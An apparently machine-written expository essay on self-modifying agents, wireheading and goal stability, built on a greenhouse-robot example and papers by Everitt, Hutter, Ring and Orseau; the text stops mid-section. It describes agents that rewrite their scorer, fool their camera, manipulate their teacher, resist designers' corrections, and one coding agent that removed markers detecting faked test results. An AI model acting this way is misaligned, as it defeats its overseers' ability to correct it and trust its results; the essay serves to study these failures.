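# How self-modifying agents can keep their goals fixed on the world, and when they can safely let others act for them

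## The agent, its goal and the things it can change

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions to achieve a goal. Most theories of rational choice take the goal as given and describe which actions serve it best. They assume that the agent's actions will not change the goal. That assumption is doubtful for a robot or a computer program, because the goal is stored in physical memory and a capable enough agent may find a way to write to it. *Self-modification* is any change an agent makes to its own program, including the parts that store its goal or choose its actions.

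Researchers in agent foundations, a small field, try to define mathematically what an agent is. One topic they study is what happens to an agent's goal when the agent modifies itself. Part of this topic is how the goal stays directed at the same thing in the outside world while the agent learns and rewrites itself. The rest is *delegation*, where an agent lets something else choose actions in its place and has to do so without losing the goal.

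### The standard model

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) starts from a model common to much of the field. At each time step, the agent picks an action *a* from a finite set, and the environment returns a percept *e*, which is whatever the agent's sensors deliver. The sequence of actions and percepts so far, *a*₁*e*₁*a*₂*e*₂…, is the *history*. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action for every history.

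A policy specifies what the agent does after every possible history, so ordinary learning doesn't change it. An agent that waters plants at noon until the leaves burn, and at dusk from then on, has followed the same policy throughout, because that policy prescribes noon after some histories and dusk after others. Self-modification, by contrast, replaces the policy itself.

The agent also has a belief, which assigns probabilities to the next percept given the history and the action, and a *utility function* *u*, which scores histories by how well they meet the goal, here with a number between 0 and 1. Writing *h*ₜ for the history as it stands at step *t*, the total the agent tries to make large is

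$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,t-1}\,u(h_t)$$

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later utility count for less. It also keeps the infinite sum finite, at no more than 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9, the sum is at most 10, and all the steps after the first fifty can add at most about 0.05. An agent needs a γ very close to 1 to care about the distant future.

To choose an action, the agent needs an estimate of the total future utility that follows from it. That estimate is the *value function*, and it refers to itself:

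$$Q(h,a)=\mathbb{E}_e\big(u(hae)+\gamma V(hae)\big),\qquad V(h)=Q(h,\pi(h))$$

The value of doing *a* after history *h* is an average over the percepts that might follow. For each percept, the agent adds the utility of the lengthened history to the discounted value of following policy π from there. After every history, an optimal policy picks an action with the highest value.

The second formula implicitly assumes that π will still be choosing the actions tomorrow, so it doesn't account for an action that replaces π.

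### AIXI, an agent outside its world

The reference case for all of this is AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI is a reinforcement learner, which means that each of its percepts consists of an observation *o* and a number *r*, the reward, and its goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice of action at step *k* in one line:

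$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\big(r_k+\cdots+r_m\big)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a computer program that might be the environment. Given the agent's actions, it prints observations and rewards, and *U* is the universal computer that runs it. The last sum runs over all programs whose output matches a given sequence of percepts, and weights each by its length ℓ(*q*) in bits, so that a program ten bits longer counts for about a thousandth as much. Simple worlds therefore start out more probable than complicated ones. AIXI learns only by dropping each program as soon as its output disagrees with what has happened. The bracket adds up the rewards from now until the end of a fixed lifetime *m*, without discounting. The alternating sums and maxima do the planning by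 averaging over what the world may return and taking the best action at each turn.

No computer can carry out this calculation. AIXI is only limit-computable, meaning that some procedure produces ever better guesses at its action and eventually settles on the right one, but no one can tell when it has. AIXI is still useful because it is fully specified, so a question about what an ideal reward-maximizer would do has a definite answer, at least in principle.

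It also shows clearly what the standard model leaves out. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" because its policy is fixed and nothing in the environment can overwrite it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate the point with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He presses buttons and sees pixels, and he can think about the game without thinking about himself because he isn't in it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that world, so she can't hold a complete model of it, and she is made of the same material as everything else, so her actions can change her too.

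AIXI is in Alexei's position for a mathematical reason as well. Its hypotheses are all computable environments, but AIXI itself is not computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that when the environment may contain a second AIXI, the true environment is missing from the hypotheses, so any guarantee that assumes it is among them no longer holds. The same problem would arise in a world that contained AIXI's own machinery.

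Researchers have tried to make AIXI part of the environment it acts in. Reflective AIXI expands the set of hypotheses to include programs that can consult a special oracle, which puts the agent and its environment on the same level of computability. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of it, but it still assumes unlimited computing power, and they regard its treatment of repeated self-improvement as an open question. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went much further and modelled the agent as just some of the bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Their model seems to capture every difficulty of being part of the world, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions explains much about intelligence.

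### When an action can rewrite the agent

Everitt and colleagues take a more modest approach that is more useful for questions about goals. They keep the steps, percepts and history, but split each action into two parts. The first part acts on the world as before. The second selects the agent's policy for the next step or, in another version of the model, its utility function. The agent can stay unchanged by selecting the policy or utility function it already has.

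An agent can modify itself without deliberately editing its source code. A Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has, in effect, chosen a new policy. It also matters little whether the agent changes its goal or its policy. Every policy is optimal for some utility function, such as the one that equals 1 whenever the latest action is what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. A change of goal can therefore produce any change in behaviour that a direct change of policy could.

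The model lets the agent make any modification at any time, which gives it more power than a real agent would have. This exaggeration is acceptable in a safety proof, because an agent that leaves its goal alone when it can do anything will also leave it alone when it can do less. The model also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each of its actions will do to its own program. This assumption is harder to defend, and Everitt and colleagues call relaxing it an important next step.

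### A machine that tends a greenhouse

A machine that looks after a greenhouse of tomatoes can illustrate these distinctions. It opens vents, runs water through pipes and switches lamps on and off. Its only view of the plants comes from a camera. A *scoring module*, a short piece of code, takes the record of pictures and actions and returns a number for how well the plants are doing. A *planner*, a longer piece of code, predicts the results of various actions and picks one. Both programs are files on the machine's own disk, and the machine can write to that disk, so it can rewrite either one.

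There is also a gardener, who knows what the greenhouse is for. The people who wrote the scoring module may have captured that purpose only roughly. The machine can ask her questions, and it can let her make decisions in its place.

The machine's *goal pointer* is whatever inside it determines what its goal is about. The pointer is *stable* if it keeps referring to the same thing, such as thriving tomatoes, as the machine learns and changes. Keeping a file unchanged doesn't guarantee stability, because the pictures that feed into the file could stop having anything to do with tomatoes. A machine that is supposed to learn from the gardener also has to let its estimate of the goal change.

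### Using the scoring function and mentioning it

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Snow is cold" uses the word *snow* to describe snow, whereas "*snow* has four letters" mentions the word to describe its spelling. A planner can likewise use or mention its scoring function.

Suppose the planner considers a plan to overwrite the scoring module with a line that always returns the highest score, and then let the plants die. It can rate this plan in two ways. The first is to score the imagined future *h* with the function that is in the module now, which gives *u*ₙₒw(*h*). Because the plants are dead in that future, the score is bad and the planner drops the plan. The second is to predict what the module will return once that future has arrived, which gives *u*ₗₐₜₑᵣ(*h*). By then the module will hold the new line, so the planner predicts a perfect score and no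 other plan can rate higher. The two scores are equal as long as nobody changes the module, so no test on an unmodified machine would distinguish a planner that uses the first method from one that uses the second.

A planner that uses its utility function pursues whatever that function describes, while a planner that mentions it pursues a high number from whatever ends up in its scoring module. *Robust Delegation*, a web essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates the same distinction with a box that issues rewards. An agent that seeks high output from the box has a reason to hack it. If an agent instead uses the box to evaluate its plans, the plan to hack the box scores badly. Daniel Dewey calls the second design an observation-utility maximizer. An *observation-utility agent* scores imagined futures with its current utility function instead of predicting what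 its scoring module will later output.

A reward-maximizer works against each safeguard meant to stop it from seizing its reward signal. Demski and Garrabrant write that this problem vanishes with an observation-utility agent. In a footnote, they suggest that trouble of this sort might be a use/mention violation, but add that the analysis doesn't obviously point to a remedy. The remedy isn't obvious because a planner can only use a function that already exists. When the designers can't write the goal down, the machine has to refer to it indirectly, as "what the gardener wants", which is again a mention.

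### Three ways to lose the goal

The simplest failure is the plan to overwrite the module. **The agent overwrites its goal** and then pursues the replacement just as skilfully. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it submit, instead of a move, a command that sets its utility function to the constant 1. It then has nothing to gain from chess, and its only remaining concern is that nobody changes the function back. Planning by use prevents this failure. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains a proof for one such agent, and Everitt and colleagues prove a stronger result.

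Those proofs cover only changes to the agent itself. A scoring function can stay unchanged while the goal attaches to sensor readings instead of the world. If the greenhouse module scores pictures, its present function will rate a printed photograph of ripe tomatoes in front of the lens as highly as ripe tomatoes, and higher than a difficult crop. Everitt and colleagues concede the corresponding gap in their own example, since their theorem does not stop the agent from altering the chessboard program to report wins that never took place. AIXI has this problem by design, because reward is part of its percept. The forum post *Universal agents and utility functions* describes it as maximizing the height of some bars on a screen, with no way to connect the bars to any pattern in the environment. So "vanishes" is too strong a word for an observation-utility agent whose function depends only on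 the camera's output.

*Wireheading* is the usual term for raising the measured score by tampering with whatever produces it, without achieving the goal. In this sense, the term covers both the overwritten module and the photograph. Everitt and colleagues use it only for tampering with evidence or reward on its way in from the environment, and treat a rewritten utility function separately.

The remaining failure can occur without any tampering inside the machine. Suppose the scoring function is unchanged, the camera shows the real plants, and the machine learns from the gardener what to grow. It may find that her wishes are easier to change than the greenhouse. It could word its questions so that she asks for less, or persuade her to like cacti. **The machine manipulates the source from which it learns its goal**, and the score rises because the goal has changed. Demski and Garrabrant give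 the example of a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug, which an agent bent on satisfying human preferences might have reason to hand out. Hutter lists what a robot controlled by AIXI might do in human society, including manipulating or threatening its teacher to get more reward.

*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) explains why learning values differs from learning facts. An agent that is learning values already has some, and these affect how willing it is to acquire new ones and whether it will interfere with the learning process. Planning by use, in which the agent judges every change by its present function, protects the goal from being overwritten, but it can also lead the agent to resist a teacher who is trying to correct it.

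### Successors and advisors

A goal can also go astray when another agent acts on it. A *successor* is an agent, possibly a later version of the same one, built to carry on the first agent's goal. When the greenhouse machine replaces its planner with a faster one, the faster planner is its successor and makes every decision from then on. In Demski and Garrabrant's account, the first agent decides exactly what the successor will be like, yet the successor is more intelligent and will act in situations that the first agent could not have understood. They also argue that, for an agent inside its world, building a successor that shares its goal and keeping its own goal the same over time are not deeply different problems, because its future self is just another part of the environment. The machine would like to prove in advance that the new planner will serve the tomatoes, but Löb's theorem,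 a result in mathematical logic, limits how far a reasoner can trust a system that reasons as it does.

The gardener is another kind of delegate, called an *advisor*. An advisor is an outside agent that the learner can let choose a single action. For example, the gardener decides whether to open the unlabelled canister on the shelf, and control then returns to the machine. The machine did not build her, and it cannot inspect her program or choose her goals. It defers to her because she knows things that it could not safely find out for itself. If the canister holds weedkiller, opening it would destroy the crop. The machine would then be in a *trap*, a state that it cannot leave and that permanently puts a large share of the attainable value out of reach. Trial and error cannot teach an agent to avoid a trap it has already fallen into. Under certain assumptions about the advisor, a patient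 learner that hands over choices in this way provably does almost as well as an agent that knew its environment from the start. In the greenhouse, however, the machine also learns its goal from the advisor, so if it can influence her, it can corrupt both the advice and the goal.

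## Which planning rules leave the goal intact

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued, in *The Basic AI Drives*, that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to keep its goal from changing. He made the case in prose, without mathematics. It rests on four premises:

1. The agent picks the action that it expects to serve its goal best.
2. It foresees that a change to its goal would change what it does afterwards.
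3. A future self with a different goal would do less for the present goal than a future self that still had it.
4. The agent judges the change by the goal it has now.

If all four hold, changing the goal is a bad plan, and the agent has the same reason to stop others from changing it. Keeping the goal helps achieve it, just as staying undamaged and gathering resources help achieve most goals, so the agent needs no special attachment to the goal to protect it.

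Premise 3 usually holds. But if the gardener promised to double the size of the greenhouse if the machine also started to care about peppers, the tomatoes might do better under the changed goal. Premises 2 and 4 are about how the agent plans, and a designer can easily build a planner for which one of them is false. Everitt and colleagues worked out how such planners behave.

### What an action can select

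In the policy version of their model, an action is a pair (*ă*, *p*), where *ă* might be opening a vent and *p* is the name of the policy for the next step. The model uses names because a policy assigns an action to every history, so if actions contained whole policies, the set of all policies would have to be larger than itself. A name can be a string of program code, which an interpreter turns into a policy. Some policies have no name, so no agent can select them.

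In the utility version, the pair is (*ă*, *u*′), and at the next step the agent follows a policy that is optimal for *u*′.

Both versions assume *modification independence*, which means that the utility function and the belief depend only on what the agent did in the world and what it perceived, never on the record of its rewrites. The goal therefore contains no penalty for self-modification. A penalty would be an easy way to prevent dangerous rewrites, but it would also rule out useful ones, such as a faster planner that makes the same choices. Everitt and colleagues expect it would be hard to write a utility function that permits only beneficial changes.

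Applied to the agent's belief, the assumption means that the world never reacts to what is in the agent's files. Everitt and colleagues treat this half of the assumption as mainly technical, but it excludes the gardener's offer about the peppers and every other case in which other agents can read the machine's goal and treat the machine accordingly.

### Three value functions

Once an action can rewrite the agent, the standard value function is ambiguous. It doesn't settle which utility function scores the future, or which policy the agent should expect to be acting in it. Write *u* and π for the agent's present utility function and policy, and *u*′ and π′ for the ones that its action selects. *V* with a subscript is the value if that policy makes the next choice. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways to fill in the formula:

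$$\begin{aligned}Q^{\text{hedonistic}}(h,a)&=\mathbb{E}_e\big(u'(hae)+\gamma V_{\pi}(hae)\big)\\Q^{\text{ignorant}}(h,a)&=\mathbb{E}_e\big(u(hae)+\gamma V_{\pi}(hae)\big)\\Q^{\text{realistic}}(h,a)&=\mathbb{E}_e\big(u(hae)+\gamma V_{\pi'}(hae)\big)\end{aligned}$$

A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment, so it aims for a future in which it rates its situation highly at every step. An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present utility function, but assumes it will keep following its present policy. A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts the future using the policy that would actually be in place.

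A designer gets the ignorant version by taking an ordinary planner, built on the assumption that actions only affect the outside world, and giving it write access to its own disk. Even if the agent's model of the world described the machine's hardware perfectly, the agent would still be ignorant in this sense if its value function didn't use that description.

### The greenhouse in numbers

Suppose the greenhouse machine has a discount factor of 0.9 and honest work earns 0.8 a step, for a total of 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. If the machine overwrites its scoring module with a line that always returns 1, the module's total will be 10. The rewritten machine has no reason to water anything. If the plants die at once, this future is worth 0 by the present goal.

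| Agent | Its estimate if it keeps the module | Its estimate if it rewrites the module | Choice | Worth by the original goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Rewrites | 0 |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Either | 8 or 0 |
| Realistic | 8 | 0 | Keeps | 8 |

The hedonistic machine correctly predicts that the tomatoes will die, but it rewrites the module anyway because it scores that future with the new line. It would even go through steps with a score of zero to reach the file. Two such steps still leave a total of 10 × 0.9² = 8.1, which is more than the 8 it would get without the rewrite, though three would leave only 7.3. A more patient hedonistic agent is willing to work longer for access to its own scorer. With a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are 80 without the rewrite and 100 with it, and the machine would accept 22 steps with a score of zero.

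The ignorant machine judges its options by how the tomatoes fare, but it wrongly predicts what will happen after the rewrite. It assumes its present planner will still open the vents and run the water, so it expects the plants to thrive and its present function to give them 0.8 a step. Both options therefore score 8, and something as trivial as the order in which the code lists them may decide between them.

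The realistic machine predicts that it would neglect the plants after the rewrite, and it scores that outcome with its present function. Small changes to the example don't alter its choice. If it waters the plants one last time while it rewrites the file, the plan is worth 0.8. If the rewritten machine, being indifferent, had an even chance of tending the plants as well as before, the plan would be worth 4. Both are less than the 8 it expects from leaving the file alone.

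### The theorems

Everitt and colleagues proved a general result for each agent. They measured an agent's performance by its expected total original utility, including all effects of its self-modifications.

For the hedonistic agent, let *u*′ be the function that returns 1 for every history. After any history, a policy that selects *u*′ at every step has the highest possible hedonistic value, whatever else it does in the world. Each future step scores 1, so the total is 1/(1−γ), the largest possible. This holds even if the agent correctly predicts which policy will choose its future actions.

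After the change, the agent can act arbitrarily badly by the standard of its original goal. In the worst case Everitt and colleagues describe, it cares only about surviving to keep enjoying its score, and it may then be hard to stop. Alternatively, it might not care whether anyone switches it off. They leave open what determines which outcome occurs.

The theorem for the ignorant agent compares two policies that are identical except that, after some history, they select different policies for the next step. Their ignorant values are equal because the agent predicts its later actions from its present policy, and neither its belief nor its utility function depends on which policy is selected next. The agent therefore predicts the same future under both. As a result, a policy that wrecks the agent's own program can be optimal for an ignorant agent.

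The theorem for the realistic agent is the one that matters for safety. Call the original utility function *u*₁ and the initial policy π₁, and suppose that π₁ is optimal by the realistic value function. Let πₜ be whatever policy the agent has reached by step *t* through its own rewrites. Then, for every history *h* that the agent's actual choices lead to,

$$Q_1^{\text{realistic}}\big(h,\pi_t(h)\big)=Q_1^{\text{realistic}}\big(h,\pi_1(h)\big)$$

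The subscript 1 means that scores are computed with *u*₁. In words, the rewritten agent's choice is always exactly as good, by the original goal, as the one the original agent would have made.

The proof is by induction, illustrated here with the greenhouse. It starts from the assumption that today's planner acts optimally by the original goal. Suppose this planner is about to install another that does equally well in most weather but mishandles frost. The machine's belief gives every percept some positive probability, so frost is possible. If the machine went back to the original planner instead, it would do at least as well in all other weather and strictly better in frost, so it would do better on average. Installing the inferior planner is therefore not optimal, which contradicts the assumption. So tomorrow's planner must act optimally too, and the same argument applies to each day after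 that.

The theorem allows rewrites that do no harm. It covers only situations the agent actually gets into, so a later policy may contain terrible instructions for histories that the agent's choices will never produce.

Everitt and colleagues remark that a realistic agent's good performance is nearly a tautology, because the realistic value is the expected total of the original utility. The theorem also shows that every later version inherits this good performance. An appendix to their paper explains why self-modification is so harmless in this model. For any chain of rewritten programs, some fixed policy takes the same actions in the world and has the same value, so the agent can never gain from a rewrite. A rewrite can make a real machine faster, but the model cannot represent that benefit because its policies take no time to compute.

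### Hibbard's proposition and Dewey's design

Bill Hibbard proved a related result earlier, in *Model-based Utility Functions*. He considered policies that return both an action and the policy to use next. An optimal agent of this sort always selects itself, assuming that the discount factor is constant, the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and the agent switches to another policy only for a strict improvement.

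Hibbard defends the last assumption by arguing that a rewrite that brings no improvement is not worth the trouble. He had a precedent in Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, a theoretical design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility.

That assumption matters a great deal. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's statement also holds for ignorant agents. The ignorant greenhouse machine scores both options at 8, and if ties always go to the present program, it leaves the module alone only because of that rule. Hibbard's proposition establishes that *some* optimal policy doesn't modify itself, while the later theorem establishes that *every* optimal policy of a realistic agent is safe, however it breaks ties. The stronger statement is the useful one for a safety argument, because a damaged file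 or a careless programmer can easily change how a program resolves ties.

The proposition also seems to imply that the agent will never improve its model of the world. Hibbard answers that an agent has to evaluate models by looking back and checking which one fits the record of its interactions, since it cannot evaluate a better model by forecasting with the old one. His framework already includes this kind of learning. By contrast, an agent judges a change of goal or discount factor by looking forward and evaluating the results with its present goal, so it always favours keeping that goal.

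Daniel Dewey's observation-utility agent scores imagined futures with its current utility function, so it meets Omohundro's fourth premise. The ignorant agent also meets this premise, yet it can still lose its goal. Dewey's scoring rule is necessary, but to protect its goal the agent must also meet the second premise by correctly predicting who will be acting after a rewrite. A realistic agent is an observation-utility agent that makes this prediction correctly.

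### What a realistic agent resists

A realistic agent protects its goal even when the goal contains mistakes, so it will resist designers who try to correct a badly written *u*₁.

For the same reason, a realistic agent may disable other parts of its design that are meant to change or that lower its expected utility. Everitt and colleagues give two examples. If a realistic agent learns its goal by letting its utility function change with experience, it will want to modify itself so that it stops learning. Designers also often make an agent try actions that look inferior, so that it doesn't get stuck with a false picture of the world. This exploration usually lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may remove it.

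Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, considered another case, in which an agent scores futures by human values as read on a particular date and moves that date forward on a fixed schedule. At any given moment, the agent plans as if the date will not change, so it may decide to delete the schedule from its own definition.

In all these cases, the designers want the agent's later behaviour to differ from what is optimal under its present utility function. The theorem guarantees that a realistic agent will work against them.

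### Planners that make mistakes

The theorem also assumes a perfect optimizer with perfect knowledge of its own rewrites. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the model and allowed the agent four kinds of imperfection. For each of them, they calculated how much of the value still attainable at step *t* the agent can lose in the worst case:

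| What is imperfect | Exact meaning | Worst-case loss from step *t* on |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization | At the start, the agent's choice is worth at most ε less than the best one | The smaller of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ and 1/(1−γ) |
| Utility function | For every history, the score is off by at most ε | 2ε/(1−γ) |
| Belief | For every history and action, the believed probability of any set of next percepts is off by at most ε | 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)) |
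| Discount factor | The agent uses a γ smaller than the correct one | A fixed amount that depends on the two factors |

"Ignorant" here describes an agent with an inaccurate belief and is unrelated to the ignorant value function. Only the first loss depends on *t*, and it grows exponentially until the agent has lost all it can.

For example, suppose the greenhouse planner may choose a plan worth up to 0.1 less than the best one, out of a possible 8. One plan is to tend the tomatoes for 42 steps and then install a planner that neglects them forever. Discounted back to today, the neglect reduces the plan's value by 8 × 0.9⁴², or about 0.096. This is less than 0.1, so the planner may choose this plan. But when step 43 arrives, the machine loses the full 8 it could still have achieved.

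The general proof uses the same calculation. A loss of δ at step *t*, discounted to step 1, is a loss of γᵗ⁻¹δ. The planner's accuracy guarantees only that this discounted loss is at most ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹. Tětek and colleagues also built a chain of policies, each of which selects the next, that comes within a factor γ of the bound. The worst case needs just one error, made at the start and magnified by discounting, rather than the many compounding errors that people commonly describe. A shorter-sighted agent can fail sooner. With γ = 0.5, the honest total is 1.6, and the machine could abandon the plants after only 4 steps.

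A machine that kept its planner would run it again at step 43, find that neglecting the plants now falls 8 short of the best, far outside the tolerance, and water them. A machine that has replaced its planner cannot reconsider in this way. This comparison assumes that the original planner is equally accurate in every situation it meets. A fixed policy that was within 0.1 of the best only when judged from the first step could include the same neglect from step 43 on, even without self-modification.

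The bound is also an average over what the machine may perceive. Suppose frost has a one-in-a-hundred chance of occurring at the next step, and the planner installs a successor that handles everything except frost. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.9 × 8, or about 0.07, again within the tolerance, even though the machine loses everything immediately if the frost comes.

If an agent optimizes perfectly, errors in its knowledge don't make its losses grow over time. Suppose its estimate of every policy's value is within ε of the truth. It chooses a policy that it rates at least as highly as the truly best one. It can underrate the best policy by at most ε and overrate its chosen policy by at most ε, so it loses at most 2ε. The same bound holds at every later step, because a perfect optimizer only installs planners that are as good as its current one by its own slightly wrong standard, so the error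 in that standard stays the same.

The losses can still be large from the beginning. With γ = 0.9, the total can be at most 10. A utility function that is off by 0.01 lowers it by at most 0.2, but a belief that is off by 0.01 can lower it by about 1.65. An inaccurate discount factor can be much worse. An agent with γ = 0.9 values seven steps of full score followed by nothing at about 5.2, and seven steps of nothing followed by full score forever at about 4.8, so it prefers the first. If the correct factor is 0.99, the first is worth about 7 and the second about 93. For these two factors, the bound from Tětek and colleagues allows a loss of about 87 out of 100.

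The guarantee for the utility function also requires it to be nearly right for *every* history. At γ = 0.9, once the error reaches 0.5, the bound on the loss equals the maximum total of 10 and no longer guarantees anything. A scoring module that gives the top score to a photograph of tomatoes in front of dead plants is off by almost 1. It doesn't help much if the errors are random rather than worst-case. The expected loss in the paper's example is still a quarter of the worst case, because the agent sometimes picks an inferior action whose score happens to be too high.

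Tětek and colleagues claim one correction to the earlier theorem, that its equality holds only *almost surely*, that is, except on histories of total probability zero. The two versions agree, however, because in both papers the belief gives a positive probability to every one of finitely many percepts, so every history that the agent can reach has positive probability.

How much the exponential bound matters depends on why designers discount later utility. If later utility really does count for less, the machine that abandons its plants at step 43 has lost less than 0.1, and there is little to worry about. Tětek and colleagues think designers would more likely discount because planning for the distant future takes too much computation. In that case, people who depend on the greenhouse at step 43 would lose all of it. Tětek and colleagues stress that this is a worst case and that such agents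 may do better. They also doubt that telling the agent how inaccurate it is would be enough, since its reasoning about its own errors would be subject to the same errors.

### Systems that come out of training

Everitt and colleagues treat the hedonistic theorem as a practical warning because they see ordinary reinforcement learning, which optimizes the reward arriving at each step, as an instance of the hedonistic design. Dewey had made a stronger claim in 2011, that reinforcement learners by definition act to maximize the reward they expect to observe.

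Some alignment researchers reject that premise. They see reward as a signal that strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and those computations can be about anything. A system that receives reward for growing tomatoes may come to want tomatoes. If it later discovers the reward counter, it has no particular reason to tamper with it. On this view, designers should choose rewards that instil the right values, and elaborate schemes to stop the agent from hacking its reward are unnecessary.

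The reply to this objection is that "by definition" is indeed wrong, but the problem lies in the feedback. A system that aims at tomatoes and an equally competent one that aims at whatever moves the counter behave alike wherever the counter tracks the tomatoes. Wherever it doesn't, the system that aims at the counter collects at least as much reward, so no feedback that the designers give through the counter can count against it.

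Critics answer that if the taste for tomatoes forms before the system knows anything about its training, later rewards may change little. Defenders of the older worry are tentatively sceptical, because some theory of deep networks suggests that the order in which a network sees its data has little effect. They allow that this may be less true of reinforcement learning than of language models.

The objection seems right. Training a system with reward doesn't necessarily make it hedonistic, so the theorem alone is no evidence that the system will overwrite its scorer. But the argument about feedback shows that reward training gives no assurance that it won't. The dispute about timing is empirical and remains unsettled.

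The best-known program that rewrites its own code is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia presented in 2025. It follows Schmidhuber's idea but doesn't require a proof that a change is an improvement. A language model proposes changes to the code of a programming agent, and the system tests the changed agents on benchmark tasks and builds further on the promising ones. The agents became considerably better at programming, but in at least one case an agent also raised its score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect faked test results. Systems of this kind don't meet the conditions of the realistic theorem. They select changes by benchmark results after trying them, whereas the theorem requires an agent that predicts the effects of changes and judges them by its own utility function. Language models are also far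 from perfect optimizers.

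## Goals about the world and goals about sensor readings

Suppose the greenhouse machine is a perfect realistic agent whose scoring module rates the latest picture from the camera. Honest work is worth 8 in total, as before. If the machine hangs a photograph of ripe tomatoes in front of the lens, it scores 1 a step from then on, for a total of 10, so it hangs up the photograph. It does this without changing its code, and it correctly predicts that the plants will die. The theorem about realistic agents makes this worse for the gardener, because it guarantees that every later version of the machine will act just as well, as judged by the same scoring function.

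Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, define this kind of mismatch formally. The designer's utility function scores sequences of world states, while the agent's scores histories of actions and percepts. To compare the two, they give each history the average of the designer's utility over all the state sequences that could have produced it. Misalignment is the expected difference between this average and the agent's score, once both are on the same scale. If the machine hangs up the photograph, stops watering and then sees ripe tomatoes, the module gives that history 1. The designer's average is close to 0, because the plants are dead in almost every world that fits the history. We can infer this only because the history includes the machine's actions as well as the pictures.

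### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied the problem in a general model. They split the environment into an inner environment, which contains everything that is really there, and a *delusion box*, which is any mechanism that lets the agent alter its own input. The agent's action is a pair (*d*, *a*ᵉ). The second part acts on the inner environment, which returns an observation *o*ᵉ. The first part is a program that the box runs on this observation before the agent receives it:

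$$o=d(o^e)$$

At the start, *d* passes everything through unchanged. The agent doesn't know in advance that its actions have two parts, but it can find out by exploring. In this version of the model, nothing can modify the agent's code, so any failure must come from the goal.

Ring and Orseau compared four agents built like AIXI, which differ only in what they score and how they weight the future:

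| Agent | What it scores | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in each observation, over a fixed number of steps | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations satisfy a test, which can happen only once; each step of delay halves the value | Produces observations that satisfy the test |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 for each observation it predicts correctly | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
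| Knowledge-seeking | How improbable its history was, judged at a distant step | Does not use the box consistently |

They call these results "statements" backed by "arguments", since not all of them have rigorous proofs. The argument about the reinforcement-learning agent is a short calculation. Let *P* be the probability that the agent assigns to the existence of a box, and *r̄* the average reward it expects from honest work. If it uses the box, it can expect at least *P* a step. If it doesn't, it can expect at most *r̄* in worlds with a box and 1 in worlds without one, which gives *Pr̄* + (1 − *P*). It therefore uses the box at the latest when

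$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

This threshold is about 0.83 for a greenhouse machine that earns 0.8 from honest work. The goal-seeking agent may need much less evidence. If a crop takes ten steps to grow and three forged pictures would pass the test, the box is the better plan once its probability exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 128.

The prediction-seeking agent makes fewer mistakes in learning that a box exists than in learning how the whole inner environment works. Once it is convinced that the box exists, it uses the box to replace the complicated world with something easy to predict. The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite incentive, because it gains by ruling out hypotheses about its environment and learns nothing about the inner environment from the output of a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue this for an ideal version that already knows the true environment, and they expect the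 learning version to behave similarly. They suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best candidate for a general artificial intelligence.

That suggestion is not much help to someone who wants tomatoes. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) objects that the knowledge-seeking agent has a very specialized goal and could still take harmful actions to pursue it. He also notes that the argument may depend on the box being unable to generate random observations. A box that produced endless noise would keep surprising the agent.

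A reinforcement-learning agent can remain competent while deluded, because it only has to overwrite its reward. It still sees the rest of the world and can protect the altered reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, which blinds them. When Ring and Orseau also let the environment modify the agent's code, they found a special case in which the optimal reinforcement learner behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its program. They note in a footnote that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would also use the delusion box. Its proofs would not prevent this, because using the box serves its utility function.

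### Scoring a model of the world

An obvious remedy is to score the state of the world. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, put the two designs side by side for an agent that acts once:

$$V^{\text{reward}}(a)=\sum_{s,r}B(s\mid a)\,B(r\mid s)\,r,\qquad V^{\text{utility}}(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\,u(s)$$

*B* is the agent's belief, *s* is the state that results from the action, and *r* is the reward the agent observes. The reward doesn't appear in the second formula, so the agent gains nothing directly by tampering with it.

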